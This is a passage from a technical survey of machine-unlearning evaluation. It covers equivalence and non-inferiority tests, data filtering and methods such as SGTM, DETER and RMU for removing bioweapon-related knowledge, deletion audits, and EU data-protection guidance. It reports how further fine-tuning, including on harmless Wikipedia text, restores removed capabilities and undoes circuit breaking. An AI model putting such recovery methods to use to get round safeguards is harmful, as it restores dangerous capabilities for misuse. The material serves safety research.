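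Another weakness is the use of MMD, which Ribero notes is good at detecting broad shifts but can miss a change confined to rare cases, such as a model giving an unusual output only in response to one exact prompt. A leaked phone number would be such a change. Ribero and colleagues would like to use other divergences in the relative test, but the statistical theory for this doesn't exist yet.

A stricter version could still measure distance relative to the original model but reverse the null hypothesis. The developer would have to show that the distance from the unlearned to the retrained models is less than some fraction, say 10%, of the distance from the original to the retrained models. On MUSE's news questions, where the original is 30.8 points from the retrained model, this gives a margin of 3.1 points. The model unlearned by gradient ascent with retain-set training is 2.1 points away,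 so it might pass with enough runs. On verbatim copying, the margin is 3.8 points and the same model is 15.9 points below the retrained model, so it would fail. An untouched model would always fail, as would one that overshoots badly. The 10% would still need a justification based on harm.

### Testing against every valid retrained model

Ribero and colleagues suggest ideally comparing an unlearned model with all the models that a developer could get by retraining without the forget set, using any training procedure. The unlearned model would succeed if its distribution matched that of at least one of these models, so batch size and training length would no longer matter. They describe a practical test of this kind as an open problem.

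*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* describes existing methods, called credal tests, that can check whether a distribution is a mixture of several known ones. A developer could supply samples from several retraining procedures and test the unlearned models against all their mixtures. But these tests all take a match as their null hypothesis, so passing one would not establish equivalence.

The set of allowed training procedures also needs limits. If any procedure is allowed, the developer could retrain for zero steps, which produces an untrained model with nothing from the forget set, so a method that destroys the model would count as perfect unlearning. The set would also include forged training runs, in which the developer picks batches to imitate the deleted data. Someone therefore has to decide which procedures a competent developer might reasonably have used.

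Ordinary equivalence tests would be enough for a short list of acceptable procedures. A developer who names five could test against each at the 1% level and pass if any one test succeeds, which keeps the overall chance of a false pass to at most 5%. This requires five sets of retrained models instead of one. It also works only if the developer commits to the list before seeing the unlearned model, since otherwise they could search for a procedure whose retrained models happen to resemble it.

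## Removing capabilities: equivalence or maximal removal

All the tests described so far require a known forget set, because without one nobody can train the reference models. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about making biological weapons does not have one. They may have a few thousand relevant papers, but the training data also contains the same knowledge in textbooks, news reports and other papers that nobody has labelled.

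### Removing examples and removing a concept

Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for the task discussed so far, removing the effect of particular examples. They reserve "unlearning" for removing everything the model learned about the concept those examples represent. The distinction mirrors the one between training, which fits a finite set of examples, and learning, which generalises beyond them.

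Suppose the training data contains 50,000 documents about a dangerous branch of virology, and the developer has found 2,000 of them. Untraining aims for a model that trained on the other 48,000, which probably knows almost as much virology as before. Unlearning in the narrower sense aims for a model that trained on none of the 50,000. If D is the training data, F the forget set and F(full) every example of the concept in D, the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from

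Train(D without F(full))

and not merely from Train(D without F). "Indistinguishable" can have the same (ε, δ) meaning as before. If the developer has found every example, the two tasks are identical.

Otherwise untraining and unlearning can require very different changes to the model. If the 2,000 documents only repeat what the other 48,000 contain, untraining should barely change the model, while unlearning should change it a great deal. Membership inference can't show whether unlearning has succeeded, because a model might show no trace of the 2,000 documents and still retain everything it learned from the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on corrupted training data in which the developer had found only some of the bad examples, and methods designed for untraining failed badly.

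The wider definition describes what a safety team wants, but it is much harder to apply. Nobody can list every document that teaches a concept, and a partial list doesn't determine what the concept is. Two thousand papers on one family of viruses could be examples of that family, of virology or of scientific writing in general. The papers may not have been in the training data, which people applying unlearning to a large model often can't inspect. Some abilities have no corresponding set of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude these from their definition, giving edge detection as an example, since an image model could learn it from many different pictures.

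Dangerous knowledge falls in between. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. A forget set without the curriculum would not prevent a model from deriving them, but adding the curriculum would produce a model with no knowledge of chemistry.

### Filtered models as the reference

In practice, the closest thing to a model never trained on a topic is a filtered model, whose developer used software to find and discard material on that topic before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built several filtered models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

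The filter uses 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on weapons-related biology. The simple version discards any document that contains at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training. The other version passes those documents to a small classifier, which can keep them. Even the most compute-intensive combination added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

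Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. Random guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (average) |
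|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

When the filtered models couldn't compare answers, they did no better than guessing. When they could, they scored between 34% and 37%, perhaps because general biology knowledge or test-taking strategies let them rule out some options. A developer who aims for 25% on such a multiple-choice test is therefore setting the target about ten points below the score of a model trained without the subject.

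However, a filtered model is only an approximate reference. On a set of labelled documents, the simple filter, a list of terms, caught 98% of those on the target topic, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that topic. It therefore removes a lot of harmless biology and misses a little of the target material.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of documents, since a news article about a war may contain two sentences on an infectious disease. Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so the researchers removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model could read these tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, they were replaced with a placeholder.

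Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model would need about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's training computation when placeholders replaced the medical tokens, and about 1/30 when the filter removed whole documents. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than ordinary models on biology and no worse on other subjects.

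Document-filtered and token-filtered models both count as filtered, but they would make very different references. A model trained without medical documents has still been trained on thousands of medical sentences in other documents. If the aim is to remove all medical knowledge, the token-filtered model is closer to the reference model in Triantafillou and colleagues' definition. But the classifier used to filter its training data is used to find medical content, and Rathi and Radford note that some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing any.

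In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) propose Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to handle mislabelled text. SGTM reserves a small part of each layer for knowledge of the unwanted topic. Text labelled as belonging to that topic can change only the reserved part, and text confidently labelled as harmless trains the network with that part switched off. All other text trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

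Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same topic mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and the finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. The method makes training about 5% less efficient. They say they don't expect or aim to outperform a perfect filter, because the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, which is the equivalence standard applied to a capability.

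### How much training brings the capability back

Relearning speed matters more here than for deletion requests, because anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train it further. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, removed biology in several ways, and counted how many biology tokens each model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one.

| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
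|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the dataset, or about 137 million. Restoring biology knowledge in the filtered models therefore took well over half as much biology text as the dataset contained, so these models were learning the subject almost from the beginning. The RMU model needed less than a tenth of that amount, which suggests it still had most of the knowledge.

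Rathi and Radford found the same pattern in their largest models. The RMU model needed 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained using token filtering with placeholders, but only 1.5 times fewer than the one trained using document filtering. Yet before the extra training, the RMU model was substantially worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice test, but further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons quickly undid its effect. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards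 had withstood.

The unlearned models in these studies therefore under-forget compared with filtered ones, even when their test scores suggest the opposite.

### The case for removing as much as possible

After a deletion request, an unlearned model shouldn't do worse on the deleted data than a retrained model would, because the difference can reveal whose data the developer removed. This concern mostly doesn't apply to weapons knowledge, since nobody is harmed if an observer works out that a developer tried to remove it, and most developers would announce it.

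The purpose of removing a capability is to limit what someone can do with the model's help, and a model that never trained on a subject may still be dangerous. It may work out the missing knowledge from related material, as in the chemistry example, or a user can supply it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, so the combination was safer in this respect than filtering alone. (None of the models withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt.) A developer who required equivalence to the filtered model would have to reject the safer combination because it behaves too differently.

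Recent evidence also suggests that a model can be made harder to teach a subject than one trained without it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters out the 20% of the training text that looks most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the discarded documents, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

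They then trained each model on medical research papers from PubMed until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. DETER models needed more than twice as many tokens as filtered ones at every size tested. The ratio was 3 at 113 million parameters, 4 at 224 million, 14 at 521 million and 20 at about one billion.

This improves on the never-trained reference, but the absolute numbers are small. The largest DETER model recovered after 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data, while the filtered model took 0.10 million. Both figures are far below the 85 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi's models originally trained on educational web pages, so a little PubMed text would have taught them the format of research papers as well as medicine. That would help them catch up with an unfiltered model that hadn't had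 the same practice. After about eight times as much extra training, the largest DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered model, though no worse than one with token filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi trained only one original model for each setting and used a weaker form of suppression for the largest model size. Medicine is also only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Still, the result shows that a developer can do better than equivalence to a filtered model.

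### Why a low score is not enough

The same experiments also show why maximal removal shouldn't be judged by test scores. The table gives the results for the one-billion-parameter models. Its middle columns show how much worse each model is than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers, measured as extra loss.

| Method | Extra loss, medical questions | Extra loss, biology questions | PubMed tokens needed to recover |
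|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU removed the most medical capability, as measured by loss on medical questions. But that capability recovered about 14 times faster than it did with DETER, and RMU did almost twice as much damage to biology performance. A developer who chose the method with the worst medical score would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

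An experiment on the smallest models shows this even more clearly. Training software uses running averages of past gradients to guide each step. Glarou and Jaggi normally keep separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression, but they also tried sharing them. Sharing made removal look much stronger, raising the extra loss on medical papers from 0.47 to 10.99, but nearly all of the difference vanished within the first few steps of further training, and the model took no longer to recover than the one with separate averages. Sharing also raised the extra loss on biology papers from 0.57 to 25.60.

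Pushing a model below the reference can thus ruin its performance on a neighbouring subject for no lasting benefit. Even with separate averages, DETER damaged biology performance more than filtering alone did at every size. The difference on biology questions was 0.52 for the smallest models and 0.15 for the largest. The extra damage may therefore shrink as models grow, though the weaker suppression at the largest size probably explains some of the decrease.

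Filtering can also make it harder to train a model to refuse selectively, which a removal score would not measure. Rathi and Radford trained filtered models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The models trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

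Neither side's evidence rules out the other's main point. Removing more than filtering does can make a model safer, as DETER shows, but a low score doesn't show that a developer has removed more. A good standard must therefore let a model be less capable than the reference in the dangerous subject, while checking that the loss lasts and is limited to that subject.

### A one-sided standard

Medicine has a suitable test for this. A non-inferiority trial asks whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an established one, and doesn't penalise it for being better. For capability removal, "worse" means more dangerous. Let A be a model's score on questions about the dangerous subject, and θ the largest excess over the filtered models that the developer has justified in advance. The hypotheses are:

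H₀: A(unlearned) − A(filtered) ≥ θ

H₁: A(unlearned) − A(filtered) < θ

This is one half of TOST, so a small or noisy experiment still doesn't help the model pass. But a model that scores far below the filtered ones also passes, which is why the standard needs a second requirement. Let T be the amount of further training needed to restore the capability. The unlearned model must not relearn much faster than the filtered ones:

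H₀: T(unlearned)/T(filtered) ≤ *r*

H₁: T(unlearned)/T(filtered) > *r*

Suppose θ is 5 percentage points and *r* is 0.8, and the developer has 20 pairs of unlearned and filtered models. The unlearned models score 2 points higher on average, with a standard error of 1 point. The upper limit of the 90% confidence interval is 2 + 1.73 × 1 = 3.7 points, which is below 5, so the unlearned models pass the first test. They need 80 million tokens to relearn the subject, compared with 90 million for the filtered models, a ratio of 0.89. If the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is 0.05, the lower limit is about 0.82, which is above 0.8, so they narrowly pass the second test.

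The third requirement is a two-sided equivalence test on other abilities. The lower limit detects damage to subjects such as biology, and the upper limit detects benefits that remain outside the dangerous subject, such as the improvement in mathematics in the earlier example of the worked solutions. A developer may want a wider upper margin for abilities unrelated to the danger, since a model that writes better poetry than the reference harms nobody.

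The published averages give a rough idea of how existing methods would fare, although they come from too few training runs for a proper test:

- On Wikipedia biology, RMU's relearning ratio is 13/85, or about 0.15, so it would clearly fail.
- SGTM's ratio is about 1.1 against the weaker filter and 1.0 against the stricter one, so it might pass with enough runs.
- DETER's ratio is between 3 and 20, so it would easily pass on relearning. Its verdict would depend on how much damage to biology the developer had agreed to accept.
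- RMU applied to a filtered model has a ratio of about 1.5 in Glarou and Jaggi's largest models. It would pass on relearning, largely because the filtering had already done the work, but its extra loss on biology is more than double that of filtering alone.

The result can also depend on the choice of filter. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, RMU's ratio is about 0.67 against document filtering and 0.08 against token filtering with placeholders. A developer who set a lenient *r* of 0.5 could pass by choosing the first reference but would fail badly with the second. Both the filter and the margin have to be fixed before anyone sees the results, and someone other than the developer should probably choose the filter.

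Because relearning speed depends on the training settings, Rathi and Radford searched for the learning rate that restored each model fastest, as did Glarou and Jaggi. This is fairer than using one setting for every model, since a setting that suits the filtered model might work badly on the unlearned one. The search still covers only the methods the researchers tried, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that such experiments give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. An auditor should therefore test with unrelated training text as well as text on the subject, since an attacker could easily obtain the Wikipedia text that undid circuit breaking.

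Compute is as much of an obstacle here as for deletion requests, because a fair test needs several filtered models, each requiring a full training run. Testing smaller models would take less compute, but the DETER ratios changed almost sevenfold between the smallest and largest sizes.

### When the filtered model is itself unsafe

Non-inferiority shows that an unlearned model is not much more dangerous than one trained on data filtered to remove the subject, but it doesn't show that either model is safe. If the filtered model can give serious help to someone who pastes a few papers into the prompt, an unlearned model that gives the same help will pass. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that sufficiently large models will learn dangerous capabilities from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from material they find with a search tool. The filtered model would then become more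 dangerous as models improved, weakening the standard even if the margin stayed the same. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit on what the model can do, including when a user supplies documents.

No change to the model's parameters can remove all of the danger. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing what it produces, and argue that neither controls how people use the model's answers. Someone who already has most of a dangerous procedure might need only one harmless-looking detail about a chemical reaction. A model that explains ordinary chemistry could provide it, and the answer would look the same as one given to a student. Bogen and colleagues compare generative models with personal computers, which nobody has made incapable of harmful uses without also making them much less useful.

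This argument gives developers reason not to expect too much of removal, but no reason to avoid it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine removal with other controls, such as filters that check questions and answers. These filters need to recognise the dangerous subject, so the knowledge removed from the model may have to remain elsewhere in the system. The company can also give some users more access than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model use a database of sensitive material only when it is working for trusted users. SGTM offers another way, because one training run produces a knowledgeable model and, once the developer zeroes the reserved parameters, a safer one.

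A developer who releases the parameters loses these controls, because users can run the model without filters and train it on any data. Removal then protects mainly by increasing the time and data needed to restore the capability. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the harder of the two to obtain, and note that WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the effort of assembling truly dangerous material relates to how much a model would learn from it. Until someone measures this, a developer can't convert a relearning ratio of 0.8 or 20 into a reduction in risk.

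## An audit of a deletion, step by step

A deletion request is easier to audit than the removal of a dangerous subject, because the developer knows exactly which records to remove. If those records entered during fine-tuning, retraining without them takes little computation. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) designed an audit for this situation and ran it on small language models. They first test the measure of forgetting on models that never trained on the deleted records.

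They used two text collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (text from books), and two base models, a Llama with one billion parameters and a Qwen with 1.5 billion. For each of three seeds, they drew 1,000 records from a collection, 200 for the forget set and 800 for the retain set. They fine-tuned the base model on all 1,000 to get the model that receives the deletion request. Then they restarted from the base model and repeated the fine-tuning on only the 800 retained records to get the retrained model.

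The audit covers only what fine-tuning on the 200 records added to the base model, whose pretraining data may already have included some of these texts.

### Checking the membership measure

The audit scores each record *z* under a model θ by

s(*z*; θ) = L(θ; *z*)/L(θ₀; *z*)

where L is the average loss per token and θ₀ is the base model. Dividing by the base model's loss allows for the fact that some texts are harder to predict than others. If a record's loss was 3.0 in the base model and is 2.4 after fine-tuning, its score is 0.8. A record that fine-tuning hasn't affected scores about 1.

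The auditor then calculates an AUC from the scores of the forgotten records and those of 300 comparison records that played no part in fine-tuning. Researchers often take a result near 0.5 as proof of forgetting. Gulati and Wunder accept that reading only if the retrained models also score near 0.5. They average the retrained models' AUC over the seeds and use the comparison only if

0.45 ≤ AUC(retrained) ≤ 0.55

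| Collection and model | AUC of the retrained models | Comparison usable? |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, Llama | 0.474 ± 0.003 | Yes |
| ArxivMIA, Qwen | 0.473 ± 0.027 | Yes |
| BookMIA, Llama | 0.122 ± 0.016 | No |
| BookMIA, Qwen | 0.257 ± 0.023 | No |
| BookMIA, Qwen, matched comparison records | 0.523 ± 0.025 | Yes |

On BookMIA, an auditor who expected 0.5 would conclude that the retrained models had failed to forget 200 records they never trained on.

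The problem is the comparison records. BookMIA's labels mark which texts were probably in the *pretraining* data of language models. Gulati and Wunder drew the forget and retain sets from the probable members and the comparison records from the non-members, which come from different books. Fine-tuning on the retain set probably also made the models better at predicting the forgotten texts, because both sets came from the same pool. Checking the base model beforehand would not have revealed the problem, since its AUC was about 0.46 on both collections.

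To test this explanation, they replaced the comparison records with 300 unused records from the same pool as the forget set. For Qwen, the AUC moved from 0.257 to 0.523. This is good evidence that the comparison group caused the failure in that case, although they thought of the check only after seeing the first result and didn't repeat it with Llama. A developer who expects deletion requests can avoid the problem by setting aside some records from each source before training.

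### Measuring change without a deletion

A model's loss on the forget set can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with deletion. Gulati and Wunder therefore measure each change against the one that retraining produces. For a set of records P, the targeted shift fraction (TSF) is

TSF(P) = [L(unlearned; P) − L(fine-tuned; P)] / [L(retrained; forget) − L(fine-tuned; forget)]

Suppose the loss on the forget set is 2.0 in the fine-tuned model, 2.5 in the retrained model and 2.4 in the unlearned model. The TSF on the forget set is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so unlearning has produced 80% of the increase in loss that retraining would. If the loss on the retain set rises from 2.0 to 2.05, the TSF there is 0.1.

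They also calculated the TSF for models from which nobody had deleted anything. One was a refit, made by repeating the original fine-tuning on all 1,000 records with different randomness. Another was the fine-tuned model after a routine update on 200 new records.

| Model | TSF on the forget set, ArxivMIA | TSF on the forget set, BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on all the data | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Routine update | 0.132 | 0.063 |
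| Retrained | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained, then routine update | 0.911 | 0.947 |

The refits barely changed the average loss on the forget set, so retraining variability explains little of the shift. The routine update produced 13% of the retraining effect on ArxivMIA, so a model would seem to have forgotten a little even if its developer ignored the request and kept training it. The last row matters if the developer has updated the model since the deletion, because the retrained model then needs the same update before anyone compares the two.

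### Passing every check on one model

For each seed, the unlearned model has to meet all of these conditions:

- **Membership:** its AUC lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
- **Targeted shift:** its TSF is at least 0.50 on the forget set and between −0.20 and 0.20 on the retain set.
- **Utility:** its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is at most 1.10 times the fine-tuned model's, on both the retain set and separate test data.
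- **Valid run:** training finished without an infinite or undefined loss, or a loss above 20 on any batch.

A setting of an unlearning method passes if all three seeds pass, fails if all three fail, and is otherwise inconclusive.

The retrained models met every condition on ArxivMIA with Llama. Gulati and Wunder then tried three approximate methods on the same dataset and model: gradient ascent and NPO, each with retain-set training, and SCRUB. None of the methods passed at any setting they tested.

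Gradient ascent shows why an audit has to apply the conditions together. Weak settings changed the loss on the forget set too little, and strong ones damaged the model. Four of the seven strengths in one series had an average AUC inside the 0.45–0.55 band, so an auditor who checked only membership would have approved them. In those four, perplexity on the retain set rose by a factor of between about 13 and 49 million. On BookMIA, with Qwen and the matched comparison records, an aggressive setting also reached an AUC of 0.501, closer to 0.5 than the retrained models, but it failed the utility check on every seed and wrecked the model on two of them.

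Averaging over seeds can also hide a failure. If three models have perplexity ratios of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.25, the average is 1.08, which is under the limit even though the third model fails. Gulati and Wunder found a setting of gradient ascent whose averages met the conditions for targeted shift and utility, but only one of its three models met both, and none passed the membership test.

Some of the thresholds are too loose for a test of equivalence. A model can pass on targeted shift with half of the retraining effect missing. There is also no upper limit on the forget set, so a TSF of 3 would pass, and only the membership check could detect the over-forgetting. The membership band is wrongly centred on 0.5 rather than on the retrained models' own AUC. On ArxivMIA with Llama, an unlearned model at 0.54 would pass and one at 0.44 would fail, even though the second is closer to the retrained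 average (0.034 away, compared with 0.066).

Part of the shift attributed to deletion may come from shorter training. Gulati and Wunder kept the number of passes fixed, so the retrained models took 150 steps and the fine-tuned ones 186. They acknowledge this and limit their verdict to the settings, text collections and small models they tested.

#### Finding deleted records when deletions are rare

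Gulati and Wunder used the same models to test whether an auditor could identify which records a developer had deleted. They ranked training records by how much the loss on each one changed between the fine-tuned and retrained models. This simple method and a slower one that uses gradients both separated deleted from retained records almost perfectly, with AUCs between 0.994 and 1.000.

In practice, deleted records are usually rare, and a near-perfect AUC then promises less than it seems to. If π is the share of records that someone deleted, *t* the share of those that the auditor flags and *f* the share of the other records that the auditor flags by mistake, the share of flags that are correct is

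π*t*/[π*t* + (1 − π)*f*]

Suppose the auditor flags 98% of the deleted records and 0.6% of the rest. If there is one deleted record for every 100 others, only about 62% of the flags are correct. Gulati and Wunder's projections for the two best methods range from 37% to 79%. At these rates, a flag is reason to examine a record more closely, but it doesn't establish what happened to the record.

### Turning the audit into an equivalence test

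Gulati and Wunder call their membership band an "engineering tolerance" and say explicitly that it isn't a statistical equivalence test. They fixed the band before their confirmatory runs, as an equivalence test requires, but such a test also needs enough runs to rule out a difference beyond the band's limits.

Applying TOST to their published averages shows the difference. These are the 90% confidence intervals for the retrained models' average AUC, assuming that results follow a bell curve across seeds:

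| Collection and model | Average | 90% interval from three seeds | Inside 0.45–0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, Llama | 0.474 | 0.469 to 0.479 | Yes |
| ArxivMIA, Qwen | 0.473 | 0.427 to 0.519 | No |
| BookMIA, Qwen, matched | 0.523 | 0.481 to 0.565 | No |

All three comparisons passed the original check, but only the first would pass an equivalence test. ArxivMIA with Qwen would pass with six seeds if the average and spread stayed the same.

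This calculation concerns only the measure. To judge an unlearning method, the developer has to compare unlearned models with retrained ones, using a margin justified by the harm that a larger difference could do. Once the margin is fixed, a standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each group if the true difference is zero:

*n* = 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β⁄₂)²/margin²

Here σ is the standard deviation across runs, α is the permitted chance of passing a method that isn't equivalent, and β is the permitted chance of failing one that is. Each z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the given share of results fall. The formula halves β because an equivalent method can fail by chance at either end of the range.

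Suppose accuracy on the forget set has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in both groups. The developer sets α at 0.05 and wants a 90% chance of success, so β is 0.10 and both z values are 1.645. For a margin of 3 points,

*n* = 2 × 2² × (1.645 + 1.645)²/3² = 9.6

which rounds up to 10 unlearned and 10 retrained models. For a margin of 1 point, the same calculation gives 87 of each. Dividing the margin by three multiplies the number of runs by nine.

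These numbers are optimistic, because an approximate method rarely matches retraining exactly. The last column below shows what happens if the true difference is 1 point.

| Margin | Runs per group, no true difference | Runs per group, true difference of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10 | 18 |
| 2 points | 22 | 69 |
| 1 point | 87 | No number is enough |

The formula also treats σ as known. When the developer has to estimate it from the same ten runs, the chance of success falls slightly below 90%.

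The test requires more runs when the unlearning method's results vary widely. If the two groups have different standard deviations, the sum of their squares replaces 2σ². With a standard deviation of 6 points among the unlearned models and 0.5 among the retrained ones, a 3-point margin requires 44 runs of each. Each unlearned model should start from a separately trained original, for the reasons Lanyon and colleagues gave.

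With Gulati and Wunder's membership measure, an audit that uses a margin of 0.05 in AUC requires only seven models in each group, if both groups vary as much as the retrained Qwen models did on ArxivMIA (a standard deviation of 0.027).

#### Why joint criteria need no correction

When a method has to pass every test, the auditor can run each one at the 5% level, without making it stricter, and still keep the chance of a false pass at or below 5%. Suppose a method meets the membership and utility conditions but achieves too little targeted shift. It can pass the audit only if it passes the targeted-shift test by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other tests too cannot raise that probability. The same reasoning applies whichever condition the method fails.

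An equivalent method is more likely to fail when it must pass several tests. To have a 90% chance of passing three independent tests, it must have about a 96.5% chance of passing each one. In the example above, this raises the number of runs per group from 10 to 13 for the 3-point margin, and from 87 to about 113 for the 1-point margin.

Gulati and Wunder's audit requires each individual model to pass every check, a strength that equivalence tests on averages would lose. But requiring every seed to pass works poorly in larger experiments. A method that produces an acceptable model 90% of the time would pass 73% of the time with three seeds but only 12% of the time with 20, so a developer would have a reason to run as few seeds as possible.

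A better rule is to set in advance how often runs must pass every check, and to require evidence that the method's true pass rate is at least that high. Three passes in three runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the true pass rate is above about 37%. Showing that it is at least 90%, at the same confidence level, takes 29 passes in a row.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances. As Gulati and Wunder point out, it doesn't define how to test a trained model for traces of the erased data. Presenting an equivalence test as the legal standard therefore goes beyond the text.

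The most detailed official guidance on AI models comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which advises national authorities on how to apply the GDPR. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out when a model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR. The probability of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the probability of obtaining such data through queries. Both assessments must take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant" and leaves national authorities to decide case by case.

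Anonymity and equivalence to retraining are different standards. A model retrained without one person's records may still output the addresses of everyone still in the data. That model would fully satisfy the deletion request, but it wouldn't be anonymous. It might even produce the deleted person's phone number, in the way Bogen and colleagues described.

The opinion also covers models whose developers used personal data unlawfully. An authority may fine the developer, restrict the use of the data for a time or order the erasure of part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, it may order the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model itself, if this is proportionate. In deciding, it may consider what the developer could do to put things right. The EDPB gives retraining as an example of such a remedy, but doesn't make it a standard for judging approximate unlearning.

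Unlearning is one of the extra safeguards that can help a developer justify using personal data without consent. A developer might let people report that a model has memorised or repeated their data. The developer could then reproduce the problem and assess which unlearning techniques would fix it.

The EDPB's advice on testing fits the argument for equivalence tests well. The EDPB warns authorities that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It also recommends checking whether the developer has recorded who tested the model, when, how and with what results. An audit with margins fixed in advance would provide such a record, though an authority would still have to decide what the record proves.

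In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation. The draft explains how to decide whether data is anonymous. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace the 2014 guidance on which the opinion relies. Under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If authorities apply this reasoning to models, an audit's meaning will depend on who holds the model, much as the (ε, δ) definition depends on what the observer receives.

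The other draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), lists measures that can reduce risks to people whose data a company scrapes, including limiting memorisation and making it easier for people to exercise their rights. In Britain, the Information Commission published its expectations for developers of generative AI in October 2026. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, lists individuals' rights among the five topics the Commission considered.

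The EDPB coordinated a review of how organisations handle erasure requests. IAPP's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop* quotes its finding that some relied on "inefficient anonymisation techniques" instead of deleting the data. The finding concerns organisations in general rather than AI models, but approximate unlearning is open to the same suspicion when nobody has checked the result.

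### The privacy cost of an outside audit

Gulati and Wunder's auditor has the models from before and after deletion, a retrained model, and both the deleted and the retained records. A developer has all of these, and a regulator might obtain them. An outside auditor may only be able to query the unlearned model. This creates a new problem, because the answers that reveal whether the developer deleted one person's data can also reveal whether someone else's data is still there.

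Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, study an audit in which neither side trusts the other. The developer may cheat by carrying out only part of the unlearning. If Δ is the full change that unlearning would make to the parameters, the developer releases

θ(released) = θ(original) + ηΔ

where η is 1 for an honest developer and 0 for one who leaves the model unchanged. The auditor queries the released model and receives slightly noisy probabilities. The auditor follows the agreed procedure, but also tries to learn whether a particular record is in the retain set.

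Let α be the chance that the auditor passes a dishonest developer and α′ the chance that the auditor fails an honest one. Let β be the auditor's advantage in guessing whether the retained record is there, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means certainty. Tang and colleagues prove that, apart from some error terms,

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′)

κ = |ρ|/(1 − η) × ‖*g*‖/‖G‖

In the second formula, *g* is the retained record's pull on the parameters, and G is the forget set's combined pull. ρ measures how closely the two align, on a scale from −1 to 1.

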